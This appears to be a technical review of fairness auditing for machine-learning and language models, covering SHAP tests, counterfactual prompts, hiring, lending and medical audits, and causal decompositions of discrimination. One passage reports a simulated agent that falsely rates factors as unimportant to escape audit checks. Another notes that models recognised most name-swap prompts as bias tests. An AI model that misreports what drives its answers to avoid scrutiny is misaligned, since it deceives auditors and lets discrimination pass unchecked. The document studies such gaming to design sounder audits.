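The study tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, using about 70,000 queries. The average score was 0.965 on mathematics problems but 0.709 on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. All five models averaged less than 0.75 on BBQ. A model that rated every factor 0.5 would have done better, scoring at least 0.75 because no rating could be off by more than 0.5. The tested models often rated identity as less important than it turned out to be.

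In one BBQ question, Helen and John both get hard maths questions in an interview for an engineering job. Helen does badly, while John does well and gets the job. When asked who is good at maths, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John".

| Factor | Reported importance | Share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (gender) | 0.0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 |
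| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

The model's self-report gave gender no importance, but its answer changed whenever the researchers changed gender. The self-report was therefore wrong, and it scored 0.14. The changed answers don't show that the model relied on a stereotype about women and mathematics, because the researchers changed gender by swapping the attributes of the two people. If the swap makes Helen the one who did well, "Helen" becomes the correct answer, and a model that answers from the text should change its answer. UnQover avoids this problem because its texts support neither answer.

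Zhang and colleagues also show that a model's self-reports are a bad guide to what an auditor should check. If the auditor mainly tests the factors a model rates as important, the model can avoid a test of gender by rating it zero. In a simulation, an agent that maximised its expected score under this rule rated 36.9% of factors zero when it should not have. Reserving 10% of the checks for all factors, regardless of rating, raised truthful reports to about 98%. In a fairness audit, the simplest safeguard is to test the protected attribute every time.

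### Disclosing, withholding and swapping the attribute

A model's output can differ between men and women because of their stated sex or because of other information about them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, separated these causes by writing three versions of each prompt. The first gave the person's true protected attribute, the second left it out, and the third replaced it with another value.

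| Comparison | People | Attribute in the prompt | Cause it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | different groups | true value | all causes together |
| Indirect | different groups | withheld | other feature values |
| Disclosure | same people | true value or withheld | mentioning the attribute |
| Direct | same people | true or swapped value | the stated value |
| Value | different groups | same stated value | other feature values, with the attribute visible |

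The study examined explanations of decisions rather than the decisions themselves. A separate model without access to protected attributes rejected people for credit, promotion or law school, or assigned students to remedial classes. For 100 people from each of four datasets, five language models then turned the three features that most influenced the decision, according to SHAP, into an explanation for that person.

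Most errors of fact came from feature values other than the employee's sex, and withholding sex cannot fix errors of this kind. In the promotion data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a reason for rejection in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the model correctly stated whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee in only 37% of explanations for women, compared with 70% for men.

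The stated attribute mattered more for content and tone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that characteristics such as race had played no role. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure fell to 10%. These disclaimers took up space, and explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less influential features when race was disclosed, compared with 28.0% when it was withheld.

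An auditor could use the same three prompts to study the log-odds of approval. If the log-odds changed when the true sex was swapped, the change would come from the stated sex. A difference in log-odds between men and women could also remain when sex was withheld, and it would come from the rest of their applications.

### Audits of hiring, lending and medical decisions

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call an applicant for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Names are imperfect signals of race because they also suggest social class. The table shows the difference in callback rates, in percentage points, for five of the models.

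| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white and male applicants. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. The evidence for a reversal between generations is limited because the older generation is represented by a single model. Net differences also understate how much names affect the models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants, at 3.01 points, but it gave the two applicants different answers in about 15% of pairs, and most of those differences cancelled out.

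The wording of the job advertisement can also change which group a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the answer matters. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications. None of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', and their rate of "yes" answers was 0.2 percentage points lower (95% interval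 −0.5 to +0.2). Both figures are averages over the five models, so a gap of one point in a single model could go unnoticed.

The order of applications still affects how these newer models rank them. The first application in a list gained 0.11 rank positions, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not significant. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the name or only in a hobby. In 89% of the name comparisons, the models later described the request as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from applications of varying quality, which the models almost never described as such a test.

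In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Their main test used 50 cases written by a clinician, in which the model chose between refusing an opioid, offering a low dose and offering a high dose. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a first name and pronouns, and collected three answers to each version. They also measured how often each model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same.

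None of the study's 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Answers varied far more between models, with the share of high-dose answers for the white male patient ranging from 6% to 93%. The evidence that models answer similarly for different patients is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid recommendations. Nearly all differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. In a smaller experiment with four models, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

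Other medical audits have found that models' answers vary with patients' demographics. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes one by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases. Recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment differed by race, income, housing and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification.

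## Why influence and unequal outcomes can come apart

A model can produce very different results for two groups even when the protected attribute has no influence on its output, and it may use the attribute to produce equal results. As an example of both, suppose a lender scores applicants on a measure of qualification, x, that averages 1 in group A = 0 and 0 in group A = 1. The groups are equally large, and x is normally distributed in each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is the log-odds of approval against decline, so A's attribution to it is the cross-label gap. The lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5.

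| | Score x | Score x + A |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of switching A from 0 to 1 | 0 | +1 |
| SHAP value of A in group A = 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| SHAP value of A in group A = 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Average score in group A = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average score in group A = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval rate in group A = 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Approval rate in group A = 1 | 31% | 69% |

The score x does not use A, so A's attribution is zero for everyone (except under the conditional rule, which gives A some attribution because A is correlated with x). Yet the two groups' approval rates differ by 38 percentage points. The score x + A equalizes the rates, but of two applicants with x = 0, the lender declines the one in group A = 0, who scores 0, and approves the one in group A = 1, who scores 1.

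The attributions and approval rates are not enough to determine which score is fairer. If x is accurate, x + A favours group A = 1 over equally qualified people in the other group. If x comes from a test that underrates group A = 1 by a full point, x + A corrects the error, while using x alone leaves it in the lender's decisions.

A protected attribute can influence decisions against a group even when that group has better outcomes overall. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, describe eight invented college applicants. The college admits three of the four in the protected group and two of the four others. But of two applicants with the same test score and extracurricular record, it rejects the one in the protected group and admits the other. The protected group has the higher admission rate because its test scores are higher. Equalizing the admission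 rates would make membership in the group count against applicants even more.

### When a zero attribution does imply parity

Mougan and colleagues prove that the Shapley value of the protected attribute, A, is a valid test of demographic parity in one simple case, where the model is linear and its features are independent of one another. The SHAP value of A is then its weight times A − Ā, which is zero for everyone only if the weight is zero. If the weight is zero, the output depends only on the other features, which carry no information about A. Otherwise, the output shifts with A and nothing offsets the shift.

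The result assumes that x and A are independent. This rules out proxies, which are the main reason to doubt the test. In the lender's data, x and A are correlated, so the result does not apply.

The test can then fail badly. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the protected attribute is the square of the model's only input and has no influence. But if a lender approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the people with an attribute of 4, who score either 2 or −2, and nobody with an attribute of 1.

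### Predicting group membership from the attributions

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at the attributions of all the other features. They say a model gives equal treatment if these attributions, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute. To test this, an auditor

1. computes the Shapley values of every feature except the protected attribute for a sample of people,
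2. trains a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values, and
3. measures the inspector's accuracy on new people.

The measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the inspector scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value significantly above 0.5 means the attributions differ between the groups.

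If the protected attribute is not an input, equal treatment implies demographic parity, because the attributions add up to the output minus a constant. But demographic parity does not imply equal treatment. Suppose a score is the sum of two inputs. In one group the first input averages 2 and the second −2, and in the other group these averages are swapped. The score has the same distribution in both groups, but a classifier could predict each person's group almost perfectly from the attributions.

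In simulations with 10,000 people, Mougan and colleagues trained models on three features, one of which was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when that feature affected the outcome, but stayed near 0.5 when it did not. In the latter case, an inspector given the raw features instead of the attributions gave a false positive, because the feature differed between groups even though the model did not use it.

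They also trained XGBoost models on US census data for four prediction tasks and compared pairs of racial groups. For each task, the table shows the pair that the inspector distinguished best using the attributions, and the AUC of an inspector given only the model's predictions.

| Task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
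| Employment | Black and other | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Long commute | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address as a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

The attributions gave a higher AUC than their sum in all 36 comparisons, as expected, because they contain more detail. This result shows that the test detects differences that a parity test misses, but not that those differences are unfair. On the income task, education contributed strongly to the inspector's predictions, and Mougan and colleagues call it a highly discriminatory proxy. Education also affects what people earn, so a model could use it for that reason alone.

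The name "equal treatment" is also misleading. A linear model applies the same formula to everyone, and each feature's attribution is the feature itself, shifted and rescaled. The test therefore checks whether the features the model uses differ between groups. For the lender's score x, the inspector has an AUC of about 0.76, although the lender treats equally qualified applicants identically.

The score x + A gives the same AUC, because the inspector does not take A's attribution as input. If x had the same distribution in both groups, x + A would explicitly favour one of them, but the inspector would not detect it. When a model takes the protected attribute A as an input, an auditor therefore needs to check A's attribution separately.

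The result also depends on the inspector. For one XGBoost model, the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree as the inspector to 0.821 with logistic regression, so a weak inspector can miss a difference. A practical advantage of the test is that it needs no true outcomes. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, presents it as a way to check a deployed model's predictions on new people before anyone acts on them.

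### Induced discrimination

Deleting a protected attribute from the data before training, the most obvious way to remove its influence, can shift the attribute's weight onto a correlated feature. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call the result induced discrimination.

Their example is a set of loans on which clerks charged white applicants lower interest rates:

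rate = base − x₁ − A

Here x₁ is the applicant's salary and A is race, coded below as +1 for white applicants and −1 for others. A third variable, x₂, measures the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, which the clerks ignored. Suppose that all three variables have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that salary is unrelated to the other two, and that the correlation between neighbourhood and race is r. A linear model trained on all three variables recovers the clerks' formula. Without race, the best prediction of A from the remaining variables is r·x₂, so the model learns

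rate = base − x₁ − r·x₂

The model now charges people more for living in a poor neighbourhood, which none of the clerks did. The table shows the effect for r = 0.8. Its last row uses Grabowicz and colleagues' correction, which keeps race during training and removes it afterwards.

| Model | Weight on race | Weight on neighbourhood | Average rate, non-white minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with race | −1 | 0 | 2 |
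| Trained without race | 0 | −0.8 | 1.28 |
| Trained with race, then corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting race removes all of its direct influence but closes only about a third of the gap. The last two models would both get a perfect result in an audit of race's attribution.

Grabowicz and colleagues distinguish this from direct discrimination, which they define as an influence of the protected attribute itself that the law forbids. To measure that influence they use the marginal direct effect:

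MDE(a → a′) = average over all people of [ f(x, a′) − f(x, a) ]

To compute the MDE, the analyst switches each person's attribute from a to a′, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the change in the output. Switching race from −1 to +1 gives an MDE of −2 for the clerks' formula and 0 for the model trained without race. They prefer this measure to the standard "natural" direct effect because its value does not depend on whether race affects the other features or is merely correlated with them. Like any signed average, it can be zero because opposite effects cancel.

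Induced discrimination is a change from one model to another. It occurs when the original process did not discriminate, directly or indirectly, and the new model changes the influence of a feature associated with the protected attribute. In the clerks' case, the original process did discriminate, but weight shifts onto the neighbourhood in the same way. To detect induced discrimination, an auditor needs to compare the new model with the original process or a model of it.

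### Removing the attribute after training

The correction has two steps. The developer trains a model f with the protected attribute included, so that the other features keep their own weights. For each person, the developer then averages the model's predictions over all values of the attribute:

corrected prediction = Σₐ P(A = a) × f(x, a)

P(A = a) is the share of the whole population with the value a. In the invented loan model with three labels, if 40% of applicants are women, everyone with an income of m = 1 gets probabilities of 75.8% for approve, 16.1% for refer and 8.1% for decline. Each lies between the man's and the woman's original probabilities for that label, and the three still add up to 100%.

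The shares have to come from the whole population. If the developer used the shares among people with the same x, a person from a wealthy neighbourhood would get a prediction weighted towards white applicants. In the interest-rate example, this would recreate the model trained without race.

Grabowicz and colleagues compared their correction with deleting the attribute and with three fair-learning methods: reweighting the training data, training under a fairness constraint, and adjusting the predictions afterwards. In one simulation, the protected attribute and two other features all affected the outcome. As the correlation between the attribute and the first feature rose, the model trained without the attribute relied more on that feature, but the corrected model did not. The corrected model also had a smaller gap in positive predictions between the groups.

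In another simulation, the outcome depended on only one feature, which was correlated with the protected attribute. Models trained under a fairness constraint also used a second feature that had no effect on the outcome, because it helped them satisfy the constraint while still using the first. Reweighting and adjusting the predictions gave the protected attribute an influence it did not have in the data. Grabowicz and colleagues call this reverse discrimination.

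The pattern was similar on COMPAS, German Credit (a dataset of loan applicants) and Adult. Most of the existing methods produced a smaller gap between groups than the correction did. But they relied on the protected attribute or changed the influence of a feature correlated with it, and they were less accurate.

This is good evidence that fairness methods can move influence between features, but weaker evidence that the correction is the best remedy. Grabowicz and colleagues judged methods by how well they preserved the other features' influence in the full model, which the correction does by design. All the models were logistic regressions. They also strengthened the bias in the COMPAS data by deleting the records of 500 Black defendants who had not reoffended.

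The correction cannot repair features that discrimination has already affected. If employers pay white applicants more for the same skills, a loan model that uses salary will reproduce that difference in its predictions. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend first building a model of salary, removing race's influence from it, and then using the corrected salary in the loan model.

### Train-then-mask

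Ghili and colleagues had proposed a similar method, called train-then-mask, four years earlier. The developer trains the model with the protected attribute, sets it to the same value for everyone when making predictions, and then moves the decision threshold to maximize accuracy.

Ghili and colleagues argue for train-then-mask by comparing rankings within a group. If the most accurate model that can use every feature ranks one woman above another, the order cannot be due to their sex, since both are women. If a second model reverses that order, they take this as a sign of latent discrimination, meaning that the second model has changed the weights of other features to make up for the missing attribute. Train-then-mask avoids this if the attribute never changes how the other features rank people, a condition called separability. A linear model without interactions meets the condition, but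 a neural network may not.

The table shows a linear classifier's gap in positive predictions between groups, with its accuracy in brackets. The protected attribute was sex in Adult, age in German Credit and race in COMPAS.

| Dataset | All features | Attribute deleted | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.170 (82.5%) | 0.163 (82.4%) | 0.092 (82.3%) |
| German Credit | 0.26 (75%) | 0.23 (73%) | 0.19 (74%) |
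| COMPAS | 0.35 (76.8%) | 0.22 (76.5%) | 0.20 (76.6%) |

On the Adult dataset, deleting sex barely changed the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income, while masking sex nearly halved it with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of this improvement came from predicting a high income for fewer men. Their share was 24.3% with sex deleted and 18.8% with sex masked, while the share for women rose from 8.0% to 9.6%. A change in the threshold may explain part of the result.

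For a separable model with two labels, masking and averaging rank people in the same order. For other models, the choice of mask value matters. In the loan model, everyone with m = 1 has an 84.4% probability of approval if the developer treats all applicants as men and 62.9% if all are treated as women. When there are three labels, a single threshold cannot correct for this difference, because the mask value also changes the balance between refer and decline. Averaging does not require the developer to choose a mask value.

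Neither method is designed to equalize outcomes. Both leave the lender's score x unchanged, with its gap of 1, because A had no influence on it.

### Attributing the group gap to features

Some researchers respond to this mismatch by changing what the attribution explains. Instead of asking how much each feature contributed to a person's score, they ask how much it contributed to the difference between groups. In the simplest version, from the SHAP guide to fairness measures, feature i's share of the gap is

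Dᵢ = (average of φᵢ in group A = 0) − (average of φᵢ in group A = 1)

where φᵢ is the feature's SHAP value. The shares add up to the gap in average scores. For the lender's two scores they are:

| Score | Share of x | Share of A | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x + A | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the gap comes entirely from x, and in the second, two contributions cancel. An auditor who sees the whole row cannot mistake a zero share for A, or a zero gap, as proof that A has no influence and outcomes are equal.

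Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, start from the gap itself. They multiply each person's output by a weight that depends on the person's group:

g(x) = f(x) × (−1)ᴬ / P(A)

P(A) is the share of the population in the person's group. The average of g over everyone is the average output in group A = 0 minus the average output in group A = 1. Begley and colleagues compute each feature's Shapley value for g and average it over the population. The weight is the same whichever features the calculation fixes, so it factors out of the Shapley value. The population average therefore equals Dᵢ if both calculations use the same output and comparison point.

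The formula extends to equalized odds by comparing only people with the same true outcome. For a model with several labels, an auditor can apply the formula to each label's probability separately. A feature's shares then sum to zero across the labels, because the probabilities always sum to one. The auditor could find that marital status lowers women's approval rate relative to men's and raises their relative referral rate by the same amount.

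Begley and colleagues used this method on a neural network trained on the Adult dataset. The network predicted a higher chance of a high income for men than for women. They retrained it to suppress the effect of switching a person's sex. Sex's share of the gap fell to zero, but the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and more than 98% of the predictions stayed the same. The shares of marital status and relationship grew to replace sex's share. This is induced discrimination on real data, and someone who checked only sex's attribution would have missed it.

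In another experiment, a real counterpart to the score x + A, they trained a correction that brought the network close to demographic parity and then decomposed the small remaining gap. The contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features, so the network had reached nearly equal outcomes partly by using sex.

*Shapley meets Rawls* applies the idea to true positive rates and adds significance tests. Its example model predicts high income from age, education, weekly working hours and marital status. The model correctly identifies a larger share of high-income men than of high-income women. The study divides each rate by 0.5, the rate of a random classifier, so its gap of 0.482 corresponds to about 24 percentage points. The table shows how this gap is split among the features under the Shapley value and under the equal surplus value,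 an alternative that takes less computation.

| Feature | Shapley value | Equal surplus value |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.817 |
| Years of education | 0.067 | −0.152 |
| Hours per week | 0.281 | 0.218 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |
| Total gap | 0.482 | 0.481 |

The totals differ only by rounding. A positive share widens the gap in men's favour and a negative share narrows it. The shares for age, hours and marital status are statistically significant and have the same direction under both rules. Education's share is not significant under either rule. The size of a share depends heavily on the rule, and age's share is almost twice as large under equal surplus. It would therefore be unwarranted to claim that age "causes" a certain percentage of the gap, even leaving aside questions about causation in the wider world.

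### Limits of the decomposition

A decomposition of averages can miss group differences that don't affect those averages. Mougan and colleagues give an example with two fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and a score equal to the first minus the second. People whose flips match form one group, and people whose flips differ form the other. Each flip on its own is unrelated to group membership, so both shares are zero and so is the gap in average scores. But everyone in the first group scores 0, while people in the second score either −1 or 1. A lender that approved only positive scores would approve half of the second group and none of the first.

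Mougan and colleagues conclude that checking each feature's attribution separately is neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats this criticism. The criticism is correct for parity of whole distributions, but it does not affect the narrower claim that the shares add up to the difference in averages.

A harder problem is that a feature's share does not show why the feature differs between groups. The SHAP guide illustrates this with a simulated lender and 10,000 applicants whose true risk of default is unrelated to sex. When the simulation understates women's incomes, their predicted risk rises, and the decomposition correctly identifies reported income as the source. But the decomposition would look the same if women really earned less. The lender should fix the data if women's incomes are understated,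 but has to decide how to treat the difference if it is real.

Errors in the recorded outcomes are even harder to find. In another simulation, the lender's records miss some of the women's defaults. This has no visible effect until the model includes a score for purchases from "brand X", which is correlated with sex. The model then uses this score to predict that women default less often. If the data also understate women's job histories, the two errors roughly cancel and the overall gap disappears, but women who do not buy brand X still get worse credit scores than they should.

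The guide adds sex to the model, purely as a diagnostic, to distinguish the two errors. The entire share attributed to brand X purchases moves to sex, while the share attributed to job history doesn't change. The purchases were therefore only a proxy for sex, and the error was in the recorded defaults. The entire share moves because the simulated purchases depend only on sex and chance. Real purchases might also reflect spending habits that affect default, in which case only part of their share would move.

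## From influence inside a model to causal claims about discrimination

An auditor who changes "female" to "male" on a loan application and runs the model again is experimenting on the model. Income, occupation and work history stay as they were, so any change in the output comes from that one field. It is much harder to find out what the model would have decided if the applicant had been a man all her life. She might have chosen another occupation, earned more or taken fewer career breaks, any of which would have changed other fields on her application.

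The two answers can be far apart. Suppose a model's log-odds of decline against approve are

score = 0.2A + 0.5M

where A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and M measures career breaks. Among applicants, M = 0.6A + noise, and the noise has nothing to do with sex. Changing A in the input changes the score by 0.2. The gradient, integrated gradients and the interventional Shapley value are all built on this weight. But if being a woman leads to longer career breaks, the total effect of sex on the score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, of which 0.3 passes through M. An auditor who reports 0.2 as the effect of being a woman leaves out more than half of it.

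### The average causal effect of an input

Some attribution methods use the word "causal" for the first kind of experiment. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat a trained neural network as a causal model in which the inputs cause the outputs, and define the average causal effect of an input xᵢ on an output neuron y as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline

The notation do(xᵢ = α) means that the analyst sets the input xᵢ to α for everyone, instead of selecting the people who already have that value. The expectation averages over the other inputs. The baseline is either the average of this expectation over all the values xᵢ could take or the expectation at a reference value the analyst chooses.

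An output neuron can be the logit of one label, so an auditor can calculate the effect on each label's logit and subtract one effect from another. In the invented loan model with three labels, suppose incomes are spread evenly between m = 0 and m = 1. The average approve logit is 1 if every applicant is a man and 2/3 if every applicant is a woman. With men as the reference, the average causal effect of being a woman is −1/3 on approve, 0 on refer and +1/2 on decline, and the cross-label gap between approve and decline is −5/6.

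Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer this average to integrated gradients because it does not depend on one person's other inputs. For the function y = ab, with a comparison point of (2, 2), integrated gradients attribute 3.5 to a at the input (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although a is 3 in both. They call this misleading, but it is misleading only as a summary of the function. Raising a by one adds more to y when b is 100, and an applicant who wants to know why the model declined her needs the figure for someone with her inputs.

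The method assumes that the inputs do not cause one another, although they may share a common cause. This is reasonable for the pixels of an image but not for sex and career breaks. In the linear example, the method would return 0.2 because it leaves M unchanged when it sets A.

### Does discrimination reduce to a causal effect?

In *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (2019), Khademi and Honavar propose that a decision is discriminatory if the protected attribute has a causal effect on it. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020), they apply the same test to models and conclude that a model does not discriminate if the attribute's effect on its output is negligible.

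The later paper contains a counterexample, a neural network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's age, gender and 16 voice measurements. Six estimation methods all gave a significant effect of gender, between −1.48 and −2.37, with lower predicted severity for women. Khademi and Honavar note that this agrees with the medical literature and treat it as a useful insight into the data. By their own test the model discriminates, but if the disease really is milder in women with the same voice measurements, most people would call the model accurate.

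The test can also miss discrimination. A lender that declines people from certain postcodes to avoid a racial group would pass, because race has no effect inside its model.

Khademi and Honavar (2019) applied the test to COMPAS risk scores for 3,373 people. They matched each Black defendant with similar white defendants, whose predictions they used to estimate what COMPAS would have predicted if the Black defendant had been white. Four ways of matching gave effects on the log-odds of 0.734, 0.251, 0.331 and 0.624, and only the first and last were statistically significant. The last came from the best matches and means that the odds of being predicted to reoffend were 1.87 times as high for Black defendants. They call this "strong evidence" of racial bias, which is too confident when half of the estimates could be due to chance. The records may also lack some of the information COMPAS uses,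 and if that information differs between races, the estimates include its influence. They tested how large such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn their results and judged all four estimates robust, including the two that were not statistically significant.

An auditor who can query a model can measure an input's effect on the output directly by changing the input, instead of estimating the effect from records. Estimating from records can go badly wrong. In the Parkinson's study, the six estimates for one voice measurement ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800, and both extremes were statistically significant.

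### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A protected attribute can be related to an outcome in three ways. Its direct effect does not pass through any other measured variable. Its indirect effect passes through mediators, which are variables the attribute influences, such as career breaks. A spurious effect comes from other variables that differ between the groups for reasons other than the attribute.

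*Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues, 2024) uses a decomposition whose three parts add up to the difference between the groups' average outcomes. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome a person would have with attribute a and the mediators they would have had with attribute a′. The calculation starts with the people in group A = 0.

1. Change their attribute to 1 and keep their mediators. The average change, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), is the direct effect.
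2. Let the mediators change too. The further change, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), is the indirect effect.
3. Compare the result with the people who really are in group A = 1. Any remaining difference is spurious.

In the linear example, the parts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0 if sex influences career breaks. Now suppose sex has no influence on career breaks, but the lender advertises mainly to older women and younger men, and older people have had more time to take breaks. The relation M = 0.6A + noise can still hold among the applicants, but the 0.3 would then be spurious.

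| Why women have longer breaks | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex influences career breaks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The female applicants are older | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both rows have the same model and the same data on sex, career breaks and scores, so every attribution is the same. This includes conditional Shapley values, which depend only on the association. An auditor needs to know what process generated the data to tell the rows apart.

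Kohankhaki and colleagues decomposed racial gaps in the Adult income data and in records of 466,566 home loans in Washington State in 2016. The table gives their results in percentage points.

| Outcome and groups | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, white minus non-white | 10.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Loan accepted, white minus non-white | 4.1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
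| Loan accepted, non-Asian minus Asian | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Asian applicants had almost the same acceptance rate as everyone else, but the analysis finds a direct effect of three points against them. Differences in other variables mostly offset this effect, so someone who checked only demographic parity would have missed it.

These figures depend on the assumed causal diagram. In the loan analysis, the mediators were income and loan size. Credit history was not included, so anything it contributed could appear as a direct effect of race. In the income analysis, the researchers assumed that race does not influence marital status. If it does, part of the 5.7 points is an indirect effect.

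### Berkeley admissions

Even a correct decomposition does not show which effects are unfair. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* reports that, overall, 44% of 8,442 male applicants were admitted, compared with 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments, which look quite different.

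| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. But half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while 7% of the women did. If men and women had applied to each department in the same proportions, the overall admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page. On the usual reading, sex had either little direct effect on admission or one that favoured women, but it disadvantaged women indirectly through their choice of department.

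*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, says that the indirect effect is not unfair, because women chose the more competitive departments. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows that the numbers alone can't support this conclusion, using the example of two imaginary universities. The first uses an applicant's choice of department to fit the right number of students into each one. The second wants fewer women, and lowers the admission rate in whichever departments women tend to choose. The second university is discriminating, even though both have the same causal path, in which sex influences admission only through department. If both used a model with the same weights, department would also have the same attribution.

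Everitt and colleagues suggest asking whether the decision-maker would benefit from knowing the applicant's sex. The first university would not, since it cares only about numbers in each department, while the second would. Outsiders may not be able to find out what a university wants. The idea is more practical for a model, because its developer knows what objective it was trained on.

*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias at some step. Both definitions therefore depend on a moral judgement. The second university has a bias against certain departments, which produces a disparity between men and women. Traag and Waltman say that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that we cannot answer from data. We cannot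 answer it from an attribution either, because an attribution is calculated from a model and its inputs.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every output y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

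P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's other features, U for unobserved factors that the attribute does not influence, and the subscript A←a′ means that the attribute takes the value a′. In one example from Kusner and colleagues, a law school predicts applicants' first-year grades from their earlier grades and an entrance exam. Their poster explains that the analyst uses a causal model to infer an applicant's unobserved factors, then recalculates the exam result and grades the applicant would have had if their race were different, rather than changing race and keeping the exam result.

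In the linear example, take a woman with M = 1. Since M = 0.6A + noise, her noise is 0.4, and as a man she would have had M = 0.4. Her score would have been 0.2 instead of 0.7, so the model is not counterfactually fair. A model that used only the noise would be:

score = 0.5(M − 0.6A) = −0.3A + 0.5M

This fair model has a weight of −0.3 on sex, larger in magnitude than the original model's weight. An auditor who wanted sex to have no attribution would reject the fair model.

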